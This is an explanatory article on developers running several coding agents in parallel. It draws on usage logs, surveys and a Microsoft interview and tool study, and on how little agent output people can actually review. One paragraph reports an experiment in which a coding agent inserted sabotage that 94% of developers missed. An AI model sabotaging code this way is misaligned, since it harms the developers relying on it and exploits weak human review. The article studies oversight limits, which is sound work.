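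METR, which evaluates AI models, used logs instead of recollections in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). It analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. While at least one agent was working, six of the seven averaged 1.05 to 1.52 agents at once, not counting helpers the agents had started themselves. The seventh averaged at least 2.32.

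These averages are lower than talk of agent fleets suggests. If the six never ran more than two agents, they had two running for between 5% and 52% of the time any agent was working. A later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Over 20 hours of agent activity, METR's range would mean between one and about ten hours with two agents running.

METR estimates that its staff finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI. The person who ran the most agents had the highest estimated speedup. METR considers these estimates upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use agents for optional work they otherwise wouldn't do. The estimates also don't count defects that the staff failed to notice, so they can't show whether the extra output received as much checking.

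Larger samples also suggest that most people run few agents. In April 2026, the programming website Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 69% used a single agent in their current work, 17% used several specialised agents, and 16% used several that overlapped or worked together. Some of the last group may supervise one team of agents instead of several separate runs. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an analysis of Claude Code records by jellyfishresearch, found that people ran one or two agents most of the time, though the research comes from a software vendor.

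In the Stack Overflow survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that 20–40% of sessions were auto-approved. A developer who turns off approval prompts may still read the diff and not consider that autopilot.

### What goes unread

People who run agents in parallel find it tiring. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft, chosen because they had plenty of experience doing this. On average, participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions running and 49% with one. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once. The most sessions each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could hand 20 small jobs to agents in the cloud.

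The interviewees mostly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One used to be idle while code compiled, but with five or six agents running, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another said he sometimes missed alerts when he was absorbed in one session. A third said his brain got "fried quickly" when he had to keep track of several features.

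Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, which someone supervising from a phone can't do. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but people still overlooked them more often than any other signal.

People also forgot what they had asked for. One participant concentrated on one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what he had told the agent in another. The memory-for-goals theory predicts this kind of forgetting. Seven participants kept written records of each session to avoid the problem.

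Nobody could have read everything the agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an adult reads about 5. Three agents writing continuously would produce text about 19 to 26 times as fast as one person could read it. One interviewee found long logs overwhelming and asked for summaries. Another said, "I'm not looking at code," but did read the agents' notes.

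Long and colleagues also describe an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. The most common reason, in 67% of cases, was that they had barely reviewed the code.

### More agents, but no more control

Long and colleagues built a tool to make parallel work easier. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each session, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to parallel work, used it for one project and worked without it on another. Each project had six small jobs and a 20-minute limit.

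| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

With the tool, people worked 63% faster and found the agents much easier to follow, but both differences could easily be due to chance. One participant who preferred working without the tool said he ended up "not thinking as hard" when he used it.

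This suggests that a good display can show people which agent needs help without showing them what is wrong with its work. Knowing which agent needs help matters, since 11 of the 16 participants had previously missed changes in an agent's status and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. But these are self-reports, and the trial was too short to show how a full day of such work affects anyone's judgement.

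The participants also didn't have to review or merge code. The researchers checked that people had implemented the jobs they reported as finished, but didn't look for silent defects. With the tool, the agents finished a job about every two and a quarter minutes. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who fixed a silent defect took an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. If each of the six jobs needed that long, a developer would spend 65 minutes checking what the agents had produced in about 14. She could start fewer agents or let finished work pile up, but to keep all of them busy she would have to merge most of their work without checking it that carefully.
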